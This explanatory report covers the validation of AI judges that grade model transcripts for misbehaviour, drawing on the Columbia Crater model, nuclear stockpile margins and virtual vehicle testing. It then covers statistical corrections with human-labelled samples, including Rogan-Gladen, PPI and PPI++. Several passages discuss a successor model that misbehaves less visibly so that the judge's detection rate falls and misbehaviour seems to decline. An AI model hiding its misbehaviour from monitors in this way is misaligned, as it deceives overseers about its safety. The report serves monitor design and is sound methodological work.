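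Suppose the real beam follows the curved formula and the engineers are using the straight-line program. Up to 300 kg they see discrepancies of less than 0.1 mm, so they take 0.1 mm as the typical size and 100 kg as the distance over which the similarity fades. Counting only the nearest test, the uncertainty at a distance of D kilograms from it is

0.1 mm × √(1 − exp(−D² / 100²))

This gives 0.01 mm at 310 kg and 0.08 mm at 400 kg. The band correctly widens away from the data, but it stops widening at 0.1 mm, and at 3,000 kg the program is wrong by 81 mm. The engineers could assume a discrepancy that grows with the load, but that assumption, much more than the data, would then determine the band's width. If they also tune the stiffness of the steel, they may hide the discrepancy completely, because a slightly wrong stiffness and a slightly wrong formula produce similar results over a short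 range of loads.

A more cautious method fits a trend to the mismatches, extends it to the new load, and widens the prediction on both sides by the upper edge of the trend's statistical band. If the gauge could measure the mismatches in the table exactly, a straight line fitted to them would reach 1.1 mm at 3,000 kg, and the upper edge of its 95% band would be just under 5 mm. That margin is much better than 0.1 mm but still only about a seventeenth of the true error.

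These methods work well when the intended conditions are close to the tested ones. King, Arsenlis and colleagues studied a nuclear energy problem where the available experiments are only distantly related to the system of interest. They describe the methods as less well established when the tested and intended conditions overlap barely or not at all. The National Academies note that where a direct comparison with measurements is not enough, a prediction may have to combine simulation, physical observations and expert judgment. The quality of the prediction then depends a good deal on that judgment.

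### Columbia

About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, a block of insulating foam from its fuel tank hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on re-entry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. In August 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) reported on how engineers had assessed the damage while the crew was still in orbit.

Engineers at Boeing, a contractor on the shuttle, used a program called Crater, which predicts how deep a piece of debris will cut into the heat-resistant tiles on the shuttle's underside. Its formula was a modified version of one from 1966 for tiny meteoroids:

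depth = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S^(1/4) × ρt^(1/6))

L, d and ρ are the length, diameter and density of the foam, V is the part of its speed directed into the tile, V* is the speed it needs to break the tile's coating, and S and ρt are the strength and density of the tile. For foam of a given shape, with everything else equal, the depth is proportional to d, so the formula gives a depth whether the foam is the size of a golf ball or a refrigerator.

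Engineers had compared Crater with tests on single tiles, using pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, a little larger than a golf ball. They had tested nothing larger because they did not believe anything larger could hit the shuttle. The board's comparison of Crater's limits with Columbia's foam shows that whether a case appears to fall within a model's limits depends heavily on which quantities one checks.

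| | Crater's limits | Columbia's foam |
|---|---|---|
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density (pounds per cubic foot) | 1 to 3 | 2.4 |
| Speed (feet per second) | up to 810 | about 700 |
| Diameter (inches) | 0.4 to 2.0 | 6 |
| Volume (cubic inches) | up to 3 | 1,200 |

The foam was well within limits for shape, density and speed, but its volume was 400 times the tested size. During the mission, the Boeing team used a higher estimate of 1,920 cubic inches, or 640 times the tested size.

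The formula also required the speed needed to break the coating, which no one had measured for a piece of foam as large as Columbia's. In their briefing slides, *Orbiter Assessment of STS-107 ET Bipod Insulation Ramp Impact*, Parker, Chao and colleagues (2003) listed this speed for four test sizes. It fell from 542 feet per second for the smallest piece to 208 for the largest. They used 33 feet per second for Columbia's foam. In one of their calculations, doubling that value reduced the predicted depth from 3.4 inches to 2.5.

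In six of the nine cases in the slides, Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile was thick, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted these results for two reasons. The first was that Crater had predicted too much damage in the tests with small pieces. Relying on those tests was also an extrapolation, because a formula that overestimates the damage from a piece the size of a golf ball may underestimate it for one 400 times larger. The second was that the formula ignored a denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. That reason is physical and applies to foam of any size, although it leaves open how much the layer would help.

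The wing's front edge was made of a different material, reinforced carbon, and the engineers had no tests of foam hitting it. They used a similar formula that earlier engineers had checked in 1984 against small cylinders of ice. The formula predicted that debris would go through a panel at angles above 15 degrees, and one calculation of the foam's path put the impact at 21 degrees. Because foam is softer than ice, the team judged that 21 degrees was safe. Some engineers were uncomfortable with that judgment, but nobody did another analysis.

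After the accident, the CAIB had a foam block of the estimated weight fired from a gas gun at a wing-edge panel from another shuttle. The block made a hole about 16 by 17 inches. The CAIB also reported that foam fired at low angles at tiles on a landing-gear door did insignificant damage.

Given these results, Crater's predictions for the tiles were probably too severe, and the engineers were probably right to discount them. They made the same kind of adjustment for the wing edge, where it was wrong, but they could not have learned from their test data which adjustment was safe. This complicates the usual account, in which the model correctly predicted the danger and people ignored it.

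The engineers knew they were extrapolating. At the end of one slide they wrote that the flight condition was "significantly outside of test database", but the slide's title was about the test data showing conservatism. Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information who analysed the slide for the board, suggested a headline stating that the models were irrelevant. At the briefing on 24 January the team stressed how uncertain the analysis was. An hour later a manager summarized the analysis aloud for the mission's leaders, without the slides. He mentioned a lot of uncertainty but concluded that there was no safety issue. The official minutes left out the foam strike.

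Better evidence was available from pictures of the wing in orbit. NASA staff made three separate requests for them, but managers declined to pursue the requests. The engineers in effect had to prove that they needed the pictures by using an analysis that wasn't reliable without them.

NASA stopped using Crater. According to NASA (2007), engineers ran more than 1,000 impact tests on tiles and reinforced carbon, from small samples of the carbon to whole wing-edge panels. They used the results to build and validate new physics-based models and to define the limits within which the models apply. A separate engineering group inside NASA reviewed the models before the shuttle programme adopted them. Every part of the programme also had to check its analysis tools and document their limits. Some gaps remained in 2007, when the tools for assessing one kind of repair had still not been matched with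 test data.

The Columbia accident is strong evidence that competent people can extrapolate by a factor of hundreds, document it, and still have the result treated as an answer. It is weak evidence of how often extrapolation fails, because investigators study the cases that end in disaster and not the ones that happen to work. The model also wasn't the only cause of the accident, or even the main one. The investigation board gave NASA's organizational culture as much weight as the foam.

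### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992 but still has to decide every year whether its remaining weapons are safe and reliable. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2006 that the agency responsible had adopted a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties as its main way of making that decision.

The idea applies to any component with a requirement, such as a battery. Suppose a device needs at least 24 volts and engineers expect its battery to deliver 28, a margin of 4 volts. If their estimate could be wrong by 2 volts, the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 4 / 2 = 2. Some years later, the expected output has dropped to 27 volts and the engineers are less sure how the battery ages, so the margin is 3 volts and the uncertainty is also 3 volts. The battery would pass a simple 24-volt test both times, but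 the ratio has fallen to 3 / 3 = 1, which means the possible error is now as large as the margin.

Simulation is only one source of these numbers. *Ideas Underlying Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (Pilch, Trucano and Helton, 2006) presents it as one component of a broader process for informing decisions about the stockpile. The laboratories can still test many parts individually, and they have the records of full tests from before 1992. Sandia National Laboratories, one of the three weapons laboratories, has applied QMU component by component, starting with those it considers most important.

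The ratio is only as reliable as the uncertainty estimate used to calculate it. If the battery's output could be off by 5 volts, the first ratio would have been 0.8 instead of 2. For a full nuclear explosion, engineers have to estimate part of the uncertainty without any new measurement, which is the same problem as with the beam at 3,000 kg. A senior Sandia manager told the National Research Council that uncertainty quantification was still a goal and not yet a reality.

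Congress had asked for that review because of concerns about how the laboratories were using the method. In its 2009 report, the National Research Council nevertheless called the framework "sound and valuable". The council also said the method supplements the laboratories' existing ways of assessing weapons rather than replacing them.

The stockpile shows that a large institution can base high-stakes decisions on margins, component tests and simulation for decades after losing its main test. It can't show that the decisions are correct, because the country gave up the test that would reveal a mistake. The weapons are also an easier case than a new AI model in one respect, because most of the extrapolation is from a design that was once tested in full to an aging copy of it, whereas a successor model may differ from its predecessor in ways nobody chose.

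### Simulated roads

Testing automated cars is legal, but there are too many situations to try. If a traffic scene has ten features, such as the speed of the car ahead or the wetness of the road, and each can take five values, there are about 9.8 million combinations. At one minute each, driving them all would take more than 18 years. *A Credibility Assessment Approach for Scenario-Based Virtual Testing of Automated Driving Functions* (Stadler, Montanari and colleagues, 2022) gives the size of this test space as the reason testing is moving from real to virtual roads.

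A virtual test uses connected models of the sensors, the vehicle's motion, the road and the traffic, which regulators together call a virtual toolchain. Any of these models may be wrong, and their errors can compound. For example, if the simulated radar detects a braking car a tenth of a second too early, the simulated vehicle has an extra 3 metres to stop at 108 kilometres per hour, even if the model of its brakes is accurate.

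The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the European Union. It includes principles for assessing the credibility of a virtual toolchain and specifies what the manufacturer must document. The assessment is therefore part of getting the vehicle approved, and the manufacturer must show that the simulator is credible as well as present its results.

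The same regulation describes driving scenarios to test, including another vehicle cutting into the lane and a stationary obstacle that appears when the car ahead changes lanes. It also sets out how manufacturers must report occurrences once approved vehicles are in service. According to a UK government summary, approval also depends on the manufacturer's safety concept for the vehicle and its safety management system, so a good simulation result is not enough by itself.

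Similarly, a UN regulation on driver-assistance systems, which leave the driver responsible for the car, has one annex on physical tests and another on the credibility of virtual toolchains. *ADS* (2024), a draft from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), proposed credibility provisions for planned UN rules on automated driving. The European rules are also still changing, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended them in March 2026.

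These rules are a useful precedent for validating AI judges because the simulations partly model human behaviour, which has no equations as reliable as those for a beam. The rules show that regulators will accept simulation as evidence if the manufacturer also justifies the simulator, but not yet that this justification catches bad simulators. Showing that would require comparing what simulations predicted for approved vehicles with what the vehicles then did on the road. Reports from vehicles in service could supply the data for this comparison, whereas the stockpile laboratories can expect no such data.

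### What the fields have in common

All three fields test parts when they can't test the whole. In its handbook for the modelling standard, NASA (2026) recommends validating a model piece by piece while engineers build the real system, because behaviour is easier to understand before many parts interact. Engineers can then hold the well-understood pieces of the model constant and look for errors in the rest.

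The board's foam tests also show how component tests can mislead. The foam only cracked the first carbon panel tested, which had fibreglass panels next to it. It made the large hole in the second, which had carbon panels next to it. The board thought the fibreglass might have made the first test too mild. The two tests also used different panels and foam orientations, so the adjacent panels may not explain the whole difference. But testing one panel at a time could not have revealed an effect of the panels around it. Similarly, a judge that recognizes every false statement in isolation may miss a deception spread over fifty messages.

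The second practice is to keep some real tests of the final product, even when most of the testing is simulated. For example, Columbia's investigators examined the bolt catchers, which trap pieces of the large bolts that hold the booster rockets to the fuel tank. NASA had approved the current design by extrapolating from 24-year-old tests of a version with different attachments and a different energy-absorbing core. When the board had the current version tested, every sample failed well below the expected load. One failed at 44,000 pounds, less than the 46,000 pounds a fired bolt generates. The catchers probably played no part in the accident, but a few inexpensive tests revealed a problem that NASA had missed for years by relying on analysis.

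Those figures also show how a stated margin works. Dividing 44,000 by 46,000 gives a safety factor of 0.96, and NASA required 1.4. Because the requirement was a number, nobody could argue that the part was roughly strong enough. For errors in a model itself, NASA's handbook describes a "model uncertainty factor", an extra allowance that engineers add to the results or multiply them by. They base it on past experience more than on data, which is reasonable for a familiar type of rocket but much less so for a new one.

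Finally, engineers limit what a model may be used for. NASA's handbook uses the term "permissible use" for the purposes that an organization has formally allowed. An organization might permit an AI judge to rank models from one family in English but forbid using it to certify a new family as safe.

Crater shows why a written limit may not be enough. Its limits were known, and the engineer who ran it had reservations about using it on the foam. But it was quick, and it was NASA's official tool for the purpose. More advanced programs could handle larger debris, but Boeing and NASA had not approved them because checking them against tests would have taken too long. With a crew in orbit, the choice was between Crater and no calculation. A limit is easier to respect when people have prepared another way to get the answer. NASA had one on later flights, when crews and engineers inspected the heat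 shield in orbit and the new models started from observed damage.

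## Statistical theory: correcting a judge with a human-graded sample

During Columbia's flight, nobody could measure how wrong Crater's predictions were for such a large piece of foam. Developers using an AI judge, however, can have people read some of the transcripts it has graded and count its mistakes. Once they know how often the judge errs, they can correct the overall rate calculated from its verdicts, though not the individual mistakes. Statisticians have worked out fairly exactly how many human grades this takes and when grades from an old model can be reused for a new one.

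### The bias of a raw rate

Suppose a target misbehaves in a share θ of its transcripts. The judge flags some of those, and it also flags some harmless transcripts by mistake. The share it flags in total, p, is therefore

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms in θ gives

p = J × θ + (1 − specificity)

The raw rate p is a straight-line function of the true rate θ. The two are equal for a perfect judge, but a real judge's line starts at the false-alarm rate and rises more slowly, so the raw rate is too high when the behaviour is rare and too low when it is common.

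Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, calculate when a judge's false positives and false negatives cancel. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, they cancel only when the true rate is 75%. The researchers simulated this judge on 1,000 items at 21 true rates. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true rate 95% of the time, but intervals around the judge's raw rate almost never did, except at a few of the rates tested. Having the judge grade more items would make this worse, because the interval would narrow around the wrong rate.

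Solving the line for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / J

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which have the same problem, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for AI judges. They estimate sensitivity and specificity from a labelled sample, and their confidence interval accounts for the uncertainty in both estimates. In the same simulation, with 200 labelled items, the interval contained the true value close to 95% of the time at every rate.

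### A worked example

A judge flags 3% of a model's transcripts. On a labelled sample, its sensitivity was 0.80 and its specificity 0.98. The corrected rate is

(0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.78 ≈ 1.3%

Out of 1,000 transcripts, about 13 contain the behaviour and the judge catches 10 of them. It also flags about 20 of the 987 harmless ones, so two thirds of its flags are false alarms.

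The result depends heavily on the specificity:

| Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0 |
| 0.98 | 1.3% |
| 0.99 | 2.5% |

If the specificity were 0.97, false alarms would account for every flag. To tell 0.97 from 0.99, the developer has to distinguish three false alarms per hundred harmless transcripts from one, and a sample of a hundred is too small to do that reliably. An estimate of 0.96 would make the corrected rate negative, which is impossible, so the developer would at least know that something was wrong.

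Now the developer trains a successor that misbehaves exactly as often, in 1.3% of transcripts, but less obviously. The judge's sensitivity falls to 0.40 and its specificity stays the same. It now flags

0.0128 × 0.40 + 0.9872 × 0.02 ≈ 2.5%

The developer, who doesn't know that the sensitivity has changed, applies the old correction:

(0.025 + 0.98 − 1) / 0.78 ≈ 0.6%

The successor appears to misbehave half as often as its predecessor, but it has not improved at all. The judge would also have flagged 2.5% of transcripts if the misbehavior rate had really fallen to 0.6% and the judge's sensitivity had stayed the same. More verdicts from this judge cannot distinguish a real improvement from a drop in sensitivity, because both produce the same flagged rate, so someone has to read the successor's transcripts.

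### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method skips sensitivity and specificity and estimates only the judge's net error. It is called prediction-powered inference, or PPI:

estimate = judge's rate on the unlabelled transcripts + average of (human grade − judge's grade) on the labelled ones

A grade is 1 if the behaviour is present and 0 if not. Suppose people grade 1,000 random transcripts and find the behaviour in 13, while the judge flags 30 of the same transcripts. The human grade minus the judge's grade averages −1.7 percentage points. If the judge flags 3% of the other 99,000 transcripts, the corrected estimate is 3.0 − 1.7 = 1.3%.

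This gives the same answer as Rogan-Gladen but handles a poor judge better. Rogan-Gladen divides by J, so when J is 0.1 it multiplies every sampling error by ten. PPI only subtracts. A tuned version, PPI++, also decides how much to rely on the judge:

estimate = human rate on the labelled sample + λ × (judge's rate on the unlabelled transcripts − judge's rate on the labelled ones)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value depends on how closely the judge's grades follow the human ones. It is about 0.34 for the judge in the example and 0 for a judge that grades at random.

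Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that for yes-or-no grades and large samples, PPI always has less random error than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect. PPI++ has even less, and no other standard method beats it. The proof assumes that the labelled transcripts are a random sample of the ones being measured.

They also tried the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models and pick the better one. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals, using human votes on only 10% of 414 to 494 comparisons and an AI judge on the rest. The judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% intervals from Rogan-Gladen were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, which made them nearly useless. Those from PPI++ were much narrower, at 27 to 30 points,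 but Claude's true win rates were 45%, 50% and 52%, so even these intervals could not have shown which model people preferred.

### A safety test: R-Judge

*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Martinon, Merad and Raki, 2026) presents GLIDE, a software library for these methods, and tests it on R-Judge, which is closer to a safety evaluation. R-Judge is a public set of 568 conversations between users and AI agents, which experts have marked as risky or safe. The experts found a risk in 52.5% of the conversations, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, judging without any examples, found one in 65.5%. The published figures imply a sensitivity of about 0.92 and a specificity of about 0.64, so most of this judge's errors are false alarms.

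The researchers hid all but 100 of the expert labels, estimated the risk rate, and repeated this 1,000 times with different labels hidden.

| Method | Average width of the 90% interval | Human labels that would do as well alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 human labels, no judge | 16.4 points | 100 |
| PPI++ | 13.7 points | 143 |
| PPI++ with more labels for cases the judge was unsure of | 13.5 points | 148 |
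| PPI++ applied separately to five subject areas | 13.1 points | 157 |
| Judge alone | 6.6 points | none: the interval is in the wrong place |

The corrected intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should have, despite the judge's 13-point error. So a clearly biased judge can still be useful, and this one helped as much as 43 to 57 extra expert labels would have.

However, R-Judge is an easy case in two ways. First, about half the conversations were risky, so 100 random labels contained plenty of both kinds. Martinon and colleagues' rule of thumb is to have at least 50 labels before relying on the standard intervals, but 50 random transcripts from the worked example would probably contain one true case or none. Second, the labelled and unlabelled conversations came from the same collection. GLIDE does not yet handle differences between labelled and unlabelled data, which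 arise when a developer labels an old model's transcripts and has the judge grade a new model's.

### Reusing labels from an older model

Labelled samples are expensive, so developers often collect one and reuse it as the models they test change. Lee and colleagues defend Rogan-Gladen for this situation. If the true rate changes but the judge's sensitivity and specificity don't, Rogan-Gladen still gives the right answer on average. PPI does not, because the judge's net error depends on the true rate.

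The worked example shows how large the difference can be. In each row, the developer corrects the judge's raw rate on a successor using only labels from the predecessor.

| Successor | True rate | Raw rate | Rogan-Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 1.3% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Misbehaves more, judge equally accurate | 10% | 9.8% | 10% | 8.1% | 3.6% |
| Misbehaves equally, sensitivity falls to 0.40 | 1.3% | 2.5% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

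PPI++ does worst when the true rate rises, because its fitted weight on this judge is small and its estimate stays close to the predecessor's human-graded rate. For the same reason, it comes closest in the last row only by luck. With fresh human labels on the successor's outputs, all three methods would be right on average in every row.

A developer who reuses old labels therefore has to assume that the judge's error rates carry over to the new model. Lee and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that the judge and its prompt stay the same. That argument is weak for a successor model, because the judge's sensitivity also depends on how visible the misbehaviour is. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length or style can affect judgments, and they discuss letting the error rates vary with such features. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds the judge's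 error rates into the estimate and lets them differ between groups of outputs. Both approaches help when the developer knows which features matter and has labels covering them.

### Why rare behaviour makes labels expensive

Only true cases can be used to estimate sensitivity, and 1,000 random transcripts in the example contain about 13. If the judge catches 10 of the 13, the estimate is 0.77, but the 95% interval runs from 0.46 to 0.95. Measuring a sensitivity of 0.80 to within 10 percentage points either way takes about 62 true cases, and people would have to read about 4,800 random transcripts to find them.

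Reading only the flagged transcripts leaves out the cases the judge missed, which make up about one in 380 of the unflagged transcripts in the example.

Developers can also collect true cases from elsewhere, for instance by instructing a model to misbehave. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between true cases and harmless transcripts. In the example, the rule gives about ten harmless transcripts for each true case, or roughly 90 true cases in a sample of 1,000. Developers would have to read about 7,000 randomly chosen transcripts to find 90 true cases, so they may prefer to manufacture them. But this measures the judge's sensitivity only to manufactured cases, and a model may misbehave more blatantly when instructed to than when unprompted.

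People who read 1,000 random transcripts could count the true cases themselves, without using the judge. The next table shows the approximate 95% margin of error around the 1.3% for each way of using the same 1,000 labels, assuming the judge can grade as many other transcripts as needed.

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Count the human-graded cases | ± 0.70 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ± 1.16 points |
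| PPI | ± 0.92 points |
| PPI++ | ± 0.60 points |

In the worked example, where positives are rare, Rogan-Gladen and ordinary PPI do worse than a plain human count with no judge. Lee and colleagues derived the general condition for Rogan-Gladen to beat that count. When half of all cases are positive and the judge is equally accurate on positives and negatives, its sensitivity and specificity must both exceed about 0.85. In the worked example, the specificity would have to reach about 0.994. Lee and colleagues checked seven recent judges using Chatbot Arena votes, and none met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark of chatbot answers, GPT-4.1-mini did meet it.

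Rogan-Gladen can still be the better choice if the developer pools labels from many earlier models, since the pooled sample could be far larger than one collected for a single release. But this assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for the new model as for the earlier ones.

Mistakes by the human graders also matter more here. If they wrongly mark 0.5% of harmless transcripts as misbehaviour, they add about 5 false cases to the 13 real ones, and every method in the table will count the false cases as real.

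### What zero misses in 300 checks proves

Suppose a developer reports 300 checks of a judge without a single miss. If the judge missed 1% of such cases, the chance of a clean result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So the result rules out a miss rate above 1%, with 95% confidence. What that means depends on what people checked:

- **300 true cases.** The sensitivity is at least 0.99 for cases like these.
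- **300 random unflagged transcripts.** Fewer than 1% of unflagged transcripts contain the behaviour. But when the true rate is itself around 1%, this leaves room for a great many misses. In the worked example, the sensitivity could still be as low as about 0.5.
- **300 random transcripts of any kind.** These would contain about four true cases. Catching four out of four shows only that the sensitivity is above about 0.47.

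The judge in the example misses a fifth of all true cases, yet a check of 300 random unflagged transcripts would find zero misses 45% of the time. Even if the judge's sensitivity were 0.40, the check would find zero misses 9% of the time. Anyone reporting zero misses therefore needs to state how many of the checked items were true cases and where they came from.

### Comparing two models with one labelled sample

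Many evaluations aim to find out which of two models is better. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the judge's errors often don't cancel in such a comparison, even though the same judge grades both models, and that correcting both models' scores with one shared human-graded sample can make the problem worse.

When a developer corrects model A with error rates measured on model B, the estimate for A is off by

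(θ × change in sensitivity − (1 − θ) × change in specificity) / J

where θ is A's true rate, each change is A's value minus B's, and J is the judge's J on B. For the successor in the worked example, this gives 0.0128 × (−0.40) / 0.78, or about −0.7 points, which is the false improvement. The formula also shows that specificity is the more delicate of the two when behaviour is rare. If the successor's harmless transcripts merely looked a little more suspicious, and the specificity slipped from 0.98 to 0.97, the corrected rate would double.

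Because the formula divides by J, a low J magnifies any mismatch. More sophisticated methods don't avoid this while using a shared sample. Fiedler proves that PPI++, when adapted to share labels between models, becomes Rogan-Gladen. He recommends checking each model's J and the difference between the two values before trusting a corrected comparison.

Fiedler simulated pairs of models whose true accuracies differed by 5 points. When J differed by only 0.05 between the two models, the shared correction's 95% intervals missed the true difference in accuracy too often even for judges of moderate quality, and more often as J fell. He then fixed J at 0.3 for one model and raised it for the other. By the time the gap in J reached 0.3, the shared correction's estimate was further from the true difference in accuracy than the uncorrected one. PPI++ with separate labels for each model stayed fairly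 accurate throughout.

Fiedler then tried real data from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions with known answers. The two targets were Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, both fairly small models. A judge read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct option. A third of the questions served as the labelled sample. For the shared correction, he used only Qwen's labels, as if Qwen were an established model and Gemma a challenger with no budget for labelling.

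In biology, Gemma was right on 76.6% of the test questions and Qwen on 71.8%, so the true difference was 4.8 points in Gemma's favour. The table gives each method's estimate of that difference in points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
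| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels, same total number | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |
| PPI++, separate labels, twice as many | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) |

The uncorrected comparison already had the wrong sign, and the shared correction moved it further from the truth, with an interval that excluded the true value by a wide margin. Mistral Large recognized 99% of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 75% of Gemma's. Its J was 0.38 on Qwen and 0.09 on Gemma. Given its error rates, the formula predicts that the shared correction would underestimate Gemma by about 46 points, which accounts for most of the actual error.

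Gemma 4 also recognized only 75% of Gemma 3's correct reasoning, though the two models come from the same family. Both judges missed some of this correct reasoning, so the cause is probably how Gemma 3 wrote its answers. Adding the second judge would therefore not have exposed the problem.

PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but made it about three times too large. One likely reason is that the questions were randomly split only once. PPI++ estimates are right on average over many splits, but with a judge this poor the method relies mostly on the labelled questions, and Gemma may have done unusually well on those.

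The checks gave clear warning in biology but not in mathematics, where Gemma was only 0.3 points ahead. J was moderate to good, and the differences in J were small enough to be chance. Even so, the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded a tie. PPI++ gave differences of −0.9 and −0.8 points, with intervals that included the true difference. A small difference in J therefore isn't enough to justify sharing labels, particularly when the models are close.

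A judge's errors sometimes cancel when it compares two models. In law, Mistral Large estimated both models' accuracy at about 70% when it was nearer 30%. Its uncorrected comparison of the two was still almost exactly right, but nobody could have known that without the answer key.

Fiedler's judges had an unusual task, and his examples don't show how often reversals happen, but they give good reason to follow his reporting rules. He wants evaluators to say whether a result is corrected and by which method, whether models share a labelled sample, and how large that sample is. He also wants them to report sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with intervals, and to make a weaker claim when these look bad. Evaluators need labelled outputs from both models to check the difference in J, so sharing a sample saves much less labelling than it was supposed to.

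*Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) asks what a developer can learn without any human labels. If outputs are simply right or wrong, and the judge does better than chance and has the same error rates on every model, then the share of outputs it marks right ranks the models correctly, although that share may be far from the true one. With three or more levels of quality, the developer generally cannot recover the true ranking, even with unlimited data, without knowing more about the judge. So the advice to use a judge's scores mainly for comparing models is sound only under fairly strong assumptions, and the assumption of equal error rates is doubtful for a successor.

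### At most half the labels

Even if every new model needs its own human labels, a judge can reduce the number required. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that when the judge makes at least as many errors as the model it grades, no correction can more than halve that number, however many transcripts the judge grades.

The proof has two steps. The best possible correction makes each human label worth

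1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the true ones. Then, if the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the target succeeds, and at least half the time, ρ² cannot exceed one half. The value of a label therefore cannot exceed two.

For example, suppose a target fails on 20 of 1,000 tasks and the judge makes 20 errors. The judge is most informative if it catches all 20 failures and wrongly flags 20 successes. Half of its 40 flags are then wrong, so a person still has to check each one. The formula gives 1.96 for this judge, and would give a lower value if some of its errors were missed failures.

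For rare misbehaviour, the theorem applies well beyond the case Dorner and colleagues present, in which the target is more capable than the judge. If success means behaving well, the condition is that the judge errs at least as often as the target misbehaves. The judge in the worked example agrees with the truth on 97.8% of transcripts, but its 2.2% error rate is still higher than the target's 1.3% misbehaviour rate, so the theorem's limit holds. The formula gives 1.36, meaning that 1,000 human labels with this judge are worth about 1,360 without it.

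A judge can also be biased despite high agreement. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with the truth 90% of the time can still score one model 10 points too high and another 10 points too low. Without further assumptions, it can reliably rank only models that differ by more than 20 points. They also give a case in which a judge ranks models in exactly the reverse order. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions, and each gets right everything the judge does, plus some questions the judge gets wrong. The judge marks those additional correct answers as wrong because they differ from its own, so the best model gets the lowest score.

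In the paper's experiments, the saving was usually smaller than the theorem allows. On MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark, and MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, adding the judge made each label worth less than two labels used alone in every case but one, when leading models graded the far weaker Llama 2 7B. The judges in these tests are now old, but the theorem depends on how the judge compares with the model it grades, and newer judges grade newer models.

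The limit assumes that grades are yes or no, although a similar result holds for PPI with graded scores. It also assumes that the correction is right on average and does not use the content of the prompts. Most importantly, it assumes that judging is about as hard as the task itself. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, and a judge that makes a tenth as many errors as its target could make each label as informative as up to 20 labels.

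Finally, the theorem assumes that the human labels come from a random sample drawn independently of the judge's verdicts, a condition Dorner and colleagues made explicit in a revised version of the paper. When the behaviour is rare, using the verdicts to choose which transcripts people label can get around the theorem's limit. In the worked example, the best split of 1,000 labels is about 220 for flagged transcripts and 780 for unflagged ones. Weighting the two groups by their true sizes then gives a margin of error of about 0.40 points instead of 0.70, so each label is worth about three drawn independently of the verdicts.

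That margin is optimistic, because the 780 unflagged transcripts would contain only about two missed cases, and the actual number could easily be zero or five by chance. But the method needs no assumption about the judge's error rates on the successor. If the sensitivity had fallen to 0.40, the same 780 transcripts would contain about six missed cases, and the estimate would rise.

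## Audits: how judges compare with people and with known answers

Statistical corrections for a judge's errors treat a trusted reference's grades as correct. Researchers have audited judges against human grades and against models in which the researchers planted flaws. Most audits against people report how often the judge and the person agree, but this rate can be high even when the judge misses almost every problem.

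### Agreement beyond chance

AICET, a research group at the National University of Singapore, had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty programs from high-school programming. Each model then judged whether the feedback from all 14 was valid. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, which summarizes the experiment behind *Beyond Consensus* (2025), reports that the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

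Suppose a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% grades 1,000 pieces of feedback, and people consider 900 of them valid.

| | People: valid | People: invalid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 864 | 75 | 939 |
| Judge rejects | 36 | 25 | 61 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The judge agrees with people on 889 of the 1,000, or 88.9%. A judge that accepted everything would agree with them slightly more often, at 90%.

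Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

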